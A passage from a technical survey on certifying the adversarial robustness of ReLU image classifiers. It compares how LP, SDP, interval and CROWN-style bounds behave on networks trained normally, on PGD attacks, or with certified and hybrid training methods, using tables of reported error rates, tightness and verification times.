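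Tang shows both possibilities in a network where every layer has d units, every weight equals the same positive number w, and there are no biases. After the first layer, all values are non-negative, so every later ReLU passes its input through unchanged and adds no error. Each later layer therefore multiplies the error from the first layer by dw. With 100 units per layer, a weight of 0.1 makes the error ten times larger at each later layer, while a weight of 0.001 makes it ten times smaller. As layers are added, the error grows without bound in the first case and approaches zero in the second.

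This result is weaker evidence about depth than it appears, because each layer multiplies both the error and the exact output by dw. The error is therefore the same fraction of the output's range at every depth. A deeper network is equivalent to a shallow one with a rescaled output, so adding layers would change margin gaps but not radius ratios.

In the same kind of network, a longer backward pass can also give a worse bound. As in the three-unit example, a lower line can allow a first-layer ReLU's output to be negative, and later layers magnify this error if dw is greater than 1. Tang proves that going all the way back to the input can give an arbitrarily worse bound than stopping at a later layer.

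There is less theory on how width affects these relaxations. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that the LP's error is at most a sum with one term per hidden unit. Each term depends on the unit's bounds, the size of its incoming weights and its outgoing weight. Wider networks have more terms, but the sum is only an upper limit, so the actual error need not grow with width. Baader and colleagues proved that no choice of depth and width makes the LP exact for every function.

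## Networks trained normally, on attacks, or on a relaxation's bound

Two networks with the same depth and width can have very different certificate gaps, because the gap depends on the weights. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, so the gap also depends on whether a loose certificate increases that loss.

### What each kind of training rewards

Normal training reduces the loss on unaltered images. Robust training aims to reduce the worst-case loss T, the highest loss anywhere in the ball around a training image. Finding T exactly at every training step would take too long, so robust training methods use an estimate, and Tjeng and colleagues group the methods by whether it is too low or too high. Training on PGD examples uses the loss that the attack reaches, which is at most T. Certified training uses a verifier's upper bound, which is at least T. If the attack falls short of T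 by A and the verifier's bound exceeds T by G, then

PGD training reduces T − A,  certified training reduces T + G.

PGD training can therefore succeed by making the network more robust, which lowers T, or by making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, which raises A. The looseness G does not directly affect PGD training, but certified training has to keep both T and G small. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) prefer upper bounds because minimising a lower bound can lead to weights for which the bound is loose, while minimising an upper bound discourages such weights.

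Certified training should therefore give a small gap for the verifier whose bound it used, but it does not limit the looseness of other verifiers. It might also lower G by allowing a higher T, which would make the network easier to certify but less robust. Normal training controls neither T nor G, so a verifier should fail to certify a large share of whatever robust images there are.

PGD training may still lower G indirectly. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a linear classifier, whose worst-case margin is m − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Training against the worst case shrinks the sum of absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. In a ReLU network, the radius of a first-layer unit's interval is ε times the sum of that unit's absolute weights, so smaller sums give narrower intervals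 and fewer unstable units.

### Gaps by training method

The MLP-B networks in the LP study allow the closest comparison, because they share an architecture, a dataset and a verifier. At ε = 0.03, the optimal LP failed to certify between 33% and 57% of the robust images on the normally trained network but only 5% to 6% on the PGD-trained one (calculated from the error rates that Salman and colleagues report). At ε = 0.1, as described above, it missed about half on the PGD-trained network and 3.3% on the LP-trained one. PGD training therefore tightens the LP, but training on the LP's own bound tightens it far more at the larger radius.

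In the ε = 0.1 pair, the LP-trained network has both the smaller gap and the lower robust error. It makes slightly more errors on unaltered images, at 4.09% compared with 3.33%.

The next table covers a wider range of networks from Tjeng and colleagues. LP_d and SDP_d mark networks trained on a bound from a linear and a semidefinite program, respectively, and each network's certificate comes from the same kind of relaxation. Adv marks networks trained on PGD attacks. The gaps and shares are calculated from the published figures.

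| Network and radius | Certificate gap | Missed share | Unstable ReLUs per image | Mean time, exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP_d-CNN_A, MNIST, 0.1 | 1.44 points | 1.5% | 121 of 4,804 (2.5%) | 3.5 s |
| LP_d-CNN_B, MNIST, 0.1 | 1.71–1.72 points | 1.8% | 312 of 48,064 (0.6%) | 46 s |
| Adv-CNN_A, MNIST, 0.1 | no certificate listed | – | 546 of 4,804 (11.4%) | 136 s |
| Adv-MLP_B, MNIST, 0.1 | 5.67 points | 6.3% | 55 of 400 (13.8%) | 3.7 s |
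| SDP_d-MLP_A, MNIST, 0.1 | 7.68–20.41 points | 10.5–23.8% | 298 of 500 (59.5%) | 312 s |
| LP_d-CNN_A, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.39–3.75 points | 6.8–7.5% | 371 of 6,244 (5.9%) | 22 s |
| LP_d-RES, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.92–1.23 points | 4.1–5.4% | 1,906 of 107,496 (1.8%) | 15 s |

On MNIST, the LP-trained networks have the smallest gaps, though the architectures also differ. The SDP_d row shows that a network can have a large gap even under the kind of bound it was trained on.

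LP_d-RES is by far the largest network in the table and has the smallest gap in points. The gap is small partly because the network misclassifies 72.93% of the unaltered images. Its robust error is about 77%, so even a verifier that certified nothing would have a gap of less than 23 points. The missed share corrects for this and is still only about 5%, so the bound must also be fairly tight. Although the network has more than 107,000 ReLUs, the relaxation has to approximate fewer than 2,000 of them for a typical image. The LP method left 559 correctly classified images undecided, and at least 436 of those have an adversarial example.

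### How training changes the unstable units

The MNIST networks LP_d-CNN_A and Adv-CNN_A have the same architecture, but Adv-CNN_A, which was trained with PGD, has 4.5 times as many unstable units. The additional unstable units make relaxations looser and exact verification slower.

On LP_d-CNN_A, the exact verifier took 3.44 seconds per image to compute bounds and 0.08 seconds for the search that followed. More than 95% of the images needed no branching. The search visited an average of 1.9 nodes per image, compared with about 750 on Adv-CNN_A. The bounds alone ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine rival classes on LP_d-CNN_A and 3.1 on Adv-CNN_A.

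This pair shows how training affects verification, but the two networks' certificate gaps can't be compared because Tjeng and colleagues list no incomplete certificate for Adv-CNN_A. Its training also included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as l1 regularisation. Xiao and colleagues found that such a penalty makes exact verification much faster, so a network trained with PGD alone would probably have been even slower to verify.

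The stability of LP_d-CNN_A's units seems to come from its training, which used a radius of 0.1. When Tjeng and colleagues increased the radius beyond 0.102, the number of units they could not prove stable rose sharply. They saw no comparable jump on SDP_d-MLP_A or Adv-MLP_B.

SDP_d-MLP_A has by far the largest share of unstable units, and the way Raghunathan and colleagues derived its training bound suggests why. Their derivation starts from the fact that no perturbation can change the margin by more than ε times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the ball. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on which units are on. The bound lets each unit be on, off or anything in between, whatever the image. If f is the rival's logit minus the true class's, this gives

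f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s

where W holds the first-layer weights and v is the difference between the two classes' output weights. The maximum is over all s with entries from 0 to 1, which describe how far each unit is switched on, and all t with entries from −1 to 1. A semidefinite program then gives an upper bound on this maximum.

The last term is the same for every image, so one program per pair of classes is enough for the whole test set. For the same reason, a unit that never switches near an image counts as much as one that does, so training on the bound doesn't directly reward stability. This probably explains why almost 60% of the units remain unstable.

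### Does a certificate need a network trained for it?

Xiao and colleagues write that a certification method works well only on models trained specifically for it. They cite an experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues on two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units. One was trained on the SDP bound and the other on Wong and Kolter's LP bound. Raghunathan and colleagues compared both certificates on both networks at ε = 0.1.

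| Training bound | PGD error | Certified error, SDP | Certified error, LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP | 22% | 93% | 26% |

There are no exact answers for these networks, but the images that one method certifies give a minimum for how many the other misses. On the network trained for the SDP method, that method proves 65% of the images robust and the LP certifies about 1%, so the LP misses at least about 98% of the robust images. On the LP-trained network, the LP proves 74% robust and the SDP method certifies 7%, so the SDP method misses at least about 91% of the robust images.

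A network from the later papers allows a test with a better LP, if Tjeng and colleagues' SDP_d-MLP_A and Salman and colleagues' ADV-MLP-A are the same network. In that case, even the optimal LP gives a certified error of 60.14%, compared with 34.77% for the network's own SDP certificates, and fails to certify 45% to 53% of the robust images.

The two papers report identical PGD and MILP errors and the same 4.18% error on unaltered images. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Salman and colleagues may have copied the earlier results. They allowed the solver three times as long per image, so a new run would probably have settled some of the images that timed out in the first.

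The origin of the weights is better evidence. Salman and colleagues took them from a folder in Tjeng and colleagues' data repository named RSL18a, which matches the initials of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. They also write that both earlier papers used this network. Tjeng and colleagues name the classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues as their source. For their SDP-trained network, Raghunathan and colleagues report an error of 4.2% on unaltered images and an SDP bound of 35%. Both figures agree with the later ones after rounding.

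Some details don't fit. Salman and colleagues describe the network as PGD-trained, and Raghunathan and colleagues did train a separate network of the same size on PGD examples, with a PGD error of 11%. Their SDP-trained network had a PGD error of 15% or 16% and an LP error of 99%, whereas the later papers report a PGD error of 11.51% and an LP-GREEDY error of 67.50%. However, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the SDP bound on the PGD-trained network was far above its PGD error, and they considered only the SDP-trained network both robust and fairly tightly bounded.

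The PGD error may be lower because Tjeng and colleagues keep pixels between 0 and 1, while the attack model in the original paper has no such limit. A similar restriction could explain the lower LP error, but Salman and colleagues don't mention one in their definition of the ball. The two labels very probably refer to the same network, in which case the PGD label is a mistake. Even if they refer to different networks, the original experiment still shows a large mismatch between the LP and an SDP-trained network.

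The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced a tighter relaxation that represents the ReLUs themselves, and reported meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. Chiu and Zhang's results, described above, are stronger evidence. On a PGD-trained network, their semidefinite method missed at most 5% of the robust images in their sample, while the LP missed about 60%. On a normally trained network, the semidefinite method missed at most 6%.

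Theory also suggests that a certificate can be tight even when the network was not trained to make it so. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a least-squares version of the attack problem. He proved that the semidefinite certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually conservative for several layers. Matching the training to the verifier therefore matters most when the relaxation is loose.

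### Training for stable ReLUs

Another approach is to train for stable units directly, without tying the network to one verifier. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to PGD training, which they call RS loss. For a unit whose input has bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. The penalty is close to −1 for a clearly stable unit and close to 1 for a very unstable one. It is 0 when l = −1 and u = 1, and about 0.995 when l = −2 and u = 2. The penalty changes fastest at u·l = −1 and hardly changes for very unstable units, so it mostly affects units that are already close to stable.

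The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to use at every training step but flags too many units as unstable. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, the plain version overestimated the number of unstable units by 128.5%. An improved version, which treats always-active units as linear so that their terms can cancel, kept the overestimate below 36.8%. Both versions flag every truly unstable unit.

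Before applying RS loss, Xiao and colleagues simplified the networks in other ways. On an MNIST network trained only on PGD examples for ε = 0.1, the exact verifier proved 19 of the first 100 images robust with a limit of one hour each. Adding l1 regularisation and setting weights below 0.001 to zero raised the share to 89.13% of the full test set, with the limit cut to 120 seconds. Removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off raised it to 91.58%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.17% to 98.94%. This simplified network is the baseline for measuring the effect of RS loss.

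With a strong penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable units and the exact verifier was 65 times faster, but test accuracy was 1.00 point lower. The next table shows the effect of the penalty weights that Xiao and colleagues chose for their main comparison.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust within 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
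| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 93.14% → 93.14% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster with little loss of accuracy. The largest gain in proofs is in the last row, where accuracy on unaltered images fell by 10 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to faster verification, so it doesn't show that the network became more robust. Exact robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28% before the change and between 20.27% and 26.78% after it, so it may have risen or fallen.

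Xiao and colleagues point out that fewer unstable units should also reduce the error of incomplete verifiers, but the proofs in the table come from an exact verifier. The results can still be compared with certified training. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, LP_d-CNN_A, which has the same architecture as the network trained with RS loss, has an exact robust accuracy of 74.21%, while the RS network's is at least 80.68%. The RS network also classifies 97.33% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.60% for LP_d-CNN_A. At this radius, training on the LP's bound made certification easier but produced a less robust and less accurate network.

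## Networks trained with interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues certified more test images by training a network with IBP than had been certified on an LP-trained one, even though IBP bounds are usually much looser than an LP's. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a MILP solver certified 91.95% of the test images on their network, compared with 74.21% for the LP-trained network. IBP alone certified 91.79%. The IBP-trained network misclassified only 1.66% of the unaltered images.

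### The loss and its schedules

For each training image, IBP gives an interval for every logit. Gowal and colleagues take the lower end for the true class t and the upper end for every rival, and call the result the worst-case logits ẑ. There may be no perturbation that produces all of these values at once. With z for the logits of the unaltered image and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss, the training loss is

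L = κ·ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, t)

The second term is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball. Merging the last layer with the margin, as described earlier, tightens the bound.

During training, the weight κ starts at 1, which is normal training, and falls steadily to 1/2 or 0, whichever works better. Meanwhile, ε rises from 0 to the training radius. On MNIST, both changes take place over 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps, after 2,000 steps of normal training. On CIFAR-10, they take half of the 100,000 steps. The training radius is usually larger than the test radius. For example, the MNIST network tested at ε = 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

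Raising ε gradually during training is essential, because random weights widen the boxes at every layer. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, networks trained without this gradual increase reached at most 11.35% accuracy, the same as a classifier that answers "1" for every test image. The other choices matter less. On the smallest architecture, the median IBP error over ten runs was 24.94% with the full method, 25.67% without merging the last layer, and 30.09% without merging and with a different loss. On the largest, the figures were 16.33%, 16.39% and 18.32%. Gowal and colleagues take the smaller differences as a sign that larger networks adapt more easily to give tight bounds.

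IBP training is also fast. One pass through the MNIST training images took 3.5 seconds on the smallest network, compared with 1.5 seconds for normal training, 8.5 for PGD training and two minutes for training on Wong and Kolter's bound.

### How the weights adapt

A linear network with one input and two hidden units shows how training can tighten the bound. Suppose the two paths from the input x to the output have weights p and −q, with p and q nonnegative. The output is (p − q)x, so the exact output interval has radius |p − q|ε, but IBP gives (p + q)ε. The network outputs x both when p = 3 and q = 2 and when p = 1 and q = 0, but the IBP interval is five times as wide as the exact one in the first case and exact in the second.

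Normal training and PGD training do not push the network from the first set of weights to the second, because their losses depend only on p − q. The IBP loss also depends on p + q, so gradient descent lowers p and q together. This does not reduce accuracy as long as the paths only cancel each other. Once the function depends on the remaining conflicts, narrowing the box further changes the function and lowers accuracy.

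Mao and colleagues prove a more general version for deep linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average loss on the IBP boxes and R(0) the loss on the unaltered inputs, so that R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss due to the boxes. Under certain conditions on how quickly the exact and IBP radii respond to the weights, they show that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0

where τ is propagation tightness, the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. A small gradient step that reduces the extra loss therefore raises tightness or leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary loss R(0), which can pull the weights in another direction.

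Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train a ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units on 13 random points. They sampled the ball around one point densely and plotted the resulting outputs inside the IBP box at several stages of training. The box was very loose at first but tightened around the outputs as training went on. In their image classifiers, the first-layer filters also became extremely sparse, which suggests that IBP training severely limits what a network of a given size can represent.

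### The gap that remains

Gowal and colleagues measured the remaining looseness by comparing IBP with a MILP solver on the same networks, using the full test sets. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried an LP relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. The IBP error minus the MILP error is therefore the smallest possible certificate gap, and the IBP error minus the error under PGD (200 steps, ten restarts) is the largest. The last three columns are calculated from the published errors. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

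| Dataset and radius | IBP error | MILP error | PGD error | IBP minus MILP | Largest possible gap | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 2.11% | 0.69 points | 0.81 points | 0.7–0.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 3.90% | 0.05 points | 0.63 points | 0.1–0.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 6.12% | 0.16 points | 2.09 points | 0.2–2.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 10.34% | 0.13 points | 4.67 points | 0.2–5.2% |
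| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 45.09% | 5.90 points | 10.79 points | 11.8–19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 65.23% | 0.48 points | 3.21 points | 1.5–9.2% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 32.46% | 1.75 points | 6.89 points | 2.8–10.2% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP fails to certify less than 1% of the robust images. The best earlier incomplete certificates, which came from a more elaborate method, missed 6.3% on the PGD-trained network Adv-MLP_B at the same radius. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the exception in the table, where IBP fails to certify at least 590 robust images.

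Gowal and colleagues find it surprising that IBP comes so close to MILP, but the two error rates will also agree, however loose IBP is, if the solver times out on nearly every image that IBP leaves undecided. Their largest architecture has 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, far more than exact verifiers can usually handle. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the MILP procedure certified a net 13 more images than IBP. Another 454 images count as errors even though PGD found no adversarial example for them. The solver may have found one for some of these and timed out on others, but the error rates don't distinguish the two cases. The gap is well established at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it could be anywhere from almost zero to more than four points.

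### Linear relaxations on IBP-trained networks

One would expect a tighter method to close some of this gap. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) scored four-layer IBP-trained networks with IBP, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's bound, which is equivalent to Fast-Lin. They ran no exact verifier in this comparison, and Gowal and colleagues used no linear relaxation in theirs, so neither comparison scores the same network with interval bounds, a linear relaxation and an exact verifier. However, every image that IBP certifies is robust, so IBP's results give a minimum for the share of robust images that the other two methods miss, calculated in the last two columns. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

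| Dataset and radius | IBP error (exact error is no higher) | CROWN error | Wong and Kolter error | Missed by CROWN, at least | Missed by Wong and Kolter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% | 18.1% | 41.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% | 61.1% | 97.5% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
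| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% | 35.0% | 67.9% |

IBP, generally the loosest of the three methods, is the tightest on every one of these networks. As in the three-unit example, a linear relaxation with a sloping lower line can allow a ReLU's output to be negative, while IBP's lower bound on that output is never below 0. Linear relaxations normally make up for such errors by tracking how units depend on one another. IBP training leaves few conflicting paths, so this tracking tightens the bounds less and the errors matter more.

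These results reflect how CROWN and Fast-Lin choose their lines and don't show that the triangle relaxation itself is worse than IBP. A lower line with slope 0 never allows a negative output, and α-CROWN could choose that line where it helps. LP-ALL, the triangle LP with the best bounds on every hidden unit, certifies every image that IBP certifies. Similarly, the SDP and LP certificates each did badly on the network trained for the other.

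### Tightness by training method

The error rates count the images IBP misses, and propagation tightness measures how loose its bounds are. Mao and colleagues measured local tightness on CIFAR-10 for five training methods, using the same four-layer convolutional architecture. Among them, COLT combines adversarial training with a relaxation tighter than IBP, and IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. Accuracies marked with an asterisk come from earlier papers.

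| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4%* | 60.7%* | 0.057 | 51.7%* | 26.7%* |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2%* | 62.0%* | 0.124 | 51.4%* | 27.9%* |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
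| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide. If tightness roughly equals the ratio of certified to true radius here, as it does in a linear network, IBP would certify a thousandth of the true radius on the PGD-trained network for 2/255 and four fifths on the IBP-trained one.

In a separate experiment with a smaller network, Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05. PGD training barely changed tightness at any radius, while IBP training raised it steadily to 0.98. PGD training can make the network more robust, but it does not remove the cancelling paths.

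Accuracy on unaltered images falls as tightness rises, at both radii in the table. It is 18 points lower after IBP training than after PGD training at 2/255, and 27 points lower at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues report a similar drop on their larger networks. At 8/255, their IBP-trained network misclassifies 50.51% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 20.33% after PGD training and 16.66% after normal training. On SVHN, the error rates are 14.82%, 6.18% and 5.13%, respectively. On MNIST, the drop in accuracy is only about one point.

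A network can have high certified accuracy without high tightness if a verifier stronger than IBP certifies it. At 2/255, the COLT network has a tightness of 0.009 but a certified accuracy of 60.7%, more than nine points above the IBP network's. At 8/255, the IBP network has the higher certified accuracy. The comparison is a little uneven because COLT's figures come from another paper, but Mao and colleagues trained and certified the SABR and IBP networks themselves, and those also differ by six points at 2/255.

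SABR can vary the penalty on loose boxes without changing the attack radius. It propagates a box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, instead of the whole ball. Setting λ to 1 gives IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives PGD training. When Mao and colleagues plotted tightness against λε, the curves for three values of λ nearly coincided, so tightness depends far more on the size of the propagated box than on ε. At ε = 2/255, lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 cut tightness to about 0.5 and raised both accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy.

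### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP training reduces accuracy considerably, but Gowal and colleagues found that it usually gives lower certified error than training on Wong and Kolter's bound, which is tighter and so overstates the worst-case loss by less. They evaluated both sets of networks with the MILP procedure. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified errors were 8.05% after IBP training and 26.92% after training on the tighter bound. On CIFAR-10, they were 67.96% and 79.21% at 8/255, and nearly equal at 2/255, at 49.98% and 49.96%. The comparison favours IBP because the tighter method was too slow for the largest architecture, but Gowal and colleagues report that IBP also does better by a significant margin at equal sizes, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

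Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied this puzzle in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). Mao and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that more precise bounds lead to harder optimisation problems. A bound can be close to the true worst case for a given set of weights and still be a poor guide to better weights. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

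IBP uses only sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so a small change in the weights always makes a small change in its bounds. In the three-unit example, by contrast, slightly narrowing one input's range made CROWN switch a slope from 1 to 0, which abruptly loosened its bound. When a training step changes a unit's bounds in this way, the loss jumps too, and the gradient before the step does not reflect this jump.

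Wong and Kolter's parallel lines have the slope u/(u − l), which changes continuously, so discontinuity can't be the whole explanation. These lines may cause difficulty because each slope depends on all the earlier weights, and the backward pass multiplies many such slopes together.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture another cause, that training on linear relaxations restricts the weights too much at large ε. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and recorded the size of the weights in its second layer. With Wong and Kolter's bound, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error began to climb. This evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the small weights could be a result of the poor optimisation rather than its cause.

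Their own training method, also called CROWN-IBP, starts from a tighter bound and then moves towards the interval bound. The margin bound in its loss is

β·(CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β)·(IBP bound)

and β usually falls during training. This is meant to avoid the very loose boxes at the start, which make pure IBP training unstable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues report a certified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.88% for IBP training. The second figure is the IBP error from the table of Gowal and colleagues' results, however, and the MILP procedure had already lowered that network's certified error to 49.98%. About 60% of the apparent improvement therefore came from the way the older network was scored.

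### Weakening the interval penalty

The best recent methods combine the IBP bound with an attack. The worst-case loss lies between the loss the attack finds and the IBP bound, so a combination can come closer to it than either does alone. SABR does this with a smaller box. It uses PGD to search the ball for a point with high loss, then uses IBP to propagate a box of radius λε around that point, kept inside the ball.

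In a linear network, one can calculate how much this weakens the penalty. Let the margin be m at the unaltered input and m − rε at the worst point in the ball, so that the IBP bound is m − rε/τ. If the attack works perfectly, moving the centre of the small box lowers the margin by (1 − λ)rε, and propagating the box lowers it by another λrε/τ. The margin that SABR uses is therefore

m − rε·[(1 − λ) + λ/τ]

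With a tightness of 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 10 for IBP, 1.9 for SABR with λ = 0.1, and 1 for the true worst case. Raising tightness still lowers the loss under SABR, but by far less than under IBP, so a network trained with SABR can keep more of its cancelling paths.

CC-IBP mixes the margins directly. It takes (1 − α) times the margin at the adversarial example plus α times the IBP bound, then computes the loss. In the linear network, this gives the same expression as SABR, with α in place of λ. MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and mixes them afterwards:

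L = α·ℓ(IBP) + (1 − α)·ℓ(attack)

The order matters because cross-entropy grows almost linearly as a margin becomes more negative, but flattens out for positive margins. The table shows this for two classes, with m = 3, rε = 1, a tightness of 0.1 and a mixing weight of 0.1.

| Training method | Margin in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2 | 0.13 |
| SABR or CC-IBP | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| MTL-IBP | 2 and −7, in separate losses | 0.81 |
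| IBP | −7 | 7.00 |

At the same α, MTL-IBP therefore penalises loose boxes more than CC-IBP does. De Palma calls a loss of this kind expressive if it moves continuously from the attack's loss to the IBP loss as α rises from 0 to 1, and always stays between the two. Earlier work found this flexibility crucial for good results.

TAPS, a related method, divides the network instead of the margin. It uses IBP on the first layers to get a box of hidden values, then runs PGD inside that box through the remaining layers. IBP tends to overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD tends to underestimate it, so the errors can partly cancel.

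None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so researchers call the training methods unsound. The certificates are still sound, because a verifier computes them after training. But IBP is loose on the resulting networks, so the verifier must be strong. De Palma describes branch and bound after training as part of this approach. The certified accuracy of a SABR or MTL-IBP network therefore measures what a complete verifier can prove within its time limit, and IBP alone could certify far fewer images.

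### Results in 2026 and the cost of verification

The mixing weight controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. Using a seven-layer network, they tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark, ranked them with fast incomplete verifiers, and certified the best with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

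The table compares one setting from each front with the result from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev that tuned the methods by grid search. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and each arrow points from the CTBench figure to the one from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Training method | Accuracy without perturbation, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy without perturbation, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
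|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% → 69.18% | 55.99% → 55.99% | 48.51% → 50.98% | 35.28% → 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% → 76.33% | 57.11% → 60.94% | 48.25% → 52.47% | 32.59% → 34.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% → 80.15% | 63.61% → 64.44% | 52.71% → 56.06% | 35.34% → 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% → 79.87% | 64.41% → 64.54% | 54.28% → 54.18% | 35.41% → 35.27% |

At 2/255, the two hybrid methods beat IBP by more than 8 points of certified accuracy and more than 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, all four methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and plain IBP gives some of the best trade-offs. Better tuning helped CROWN-IBP most at 2/255, where the best settings still used more of the tighter bound at the end of training than the best settings at 8/255, which used almost none of it. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, tuning raised SABR's certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42% and MTL-IBP's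 from 27.73% to 30.67%.

All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning settings on the test images to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the test results were worse at nearly every point of the fronts. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overstated how well these networks generalise. Part of the drop could also come from training on fewer images, if they left that fifth out of training.

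Verifying the hybrid networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the Pareto fronts unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but in these two examples it is about sixfold and sevenfold. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to prove a few more images robust.

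To recover some of the lost accuracy, De Palma first trains a teacher network on PGD examples alone, then trains a student of the same architecture with a hybrid loss such as CC-IBP. An added penalty keeps the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. For each unit in that layer, IBP gives an interval that contains the student's possible values. The strictest version of the penalty is the larger of the squared distances from the interval's two ends to the teacher's value. If the teacher's value is 2 and the interval runs from 1 to 5, the penalty is 9. It can reach zero only if the interval shrinks to the teacher's value, so it also penalises loose bounds. Less strict versions use a weight α, as CC-IBP does, to move the ends of the interval towards the student's value at the adversarial example. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs than with the same hybrid losses alone,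 and students with far higher certified accuracy than their teachers.

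## How the perturbation radius changes the gap

Tight bounds helped much more at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 results above, so the gap at one radius may not predict the gap at another well. A larger radius loosens the bounds, but it also leaves fewer robust images that a verifier could fail to certify.

### The three-unit example with a new centre

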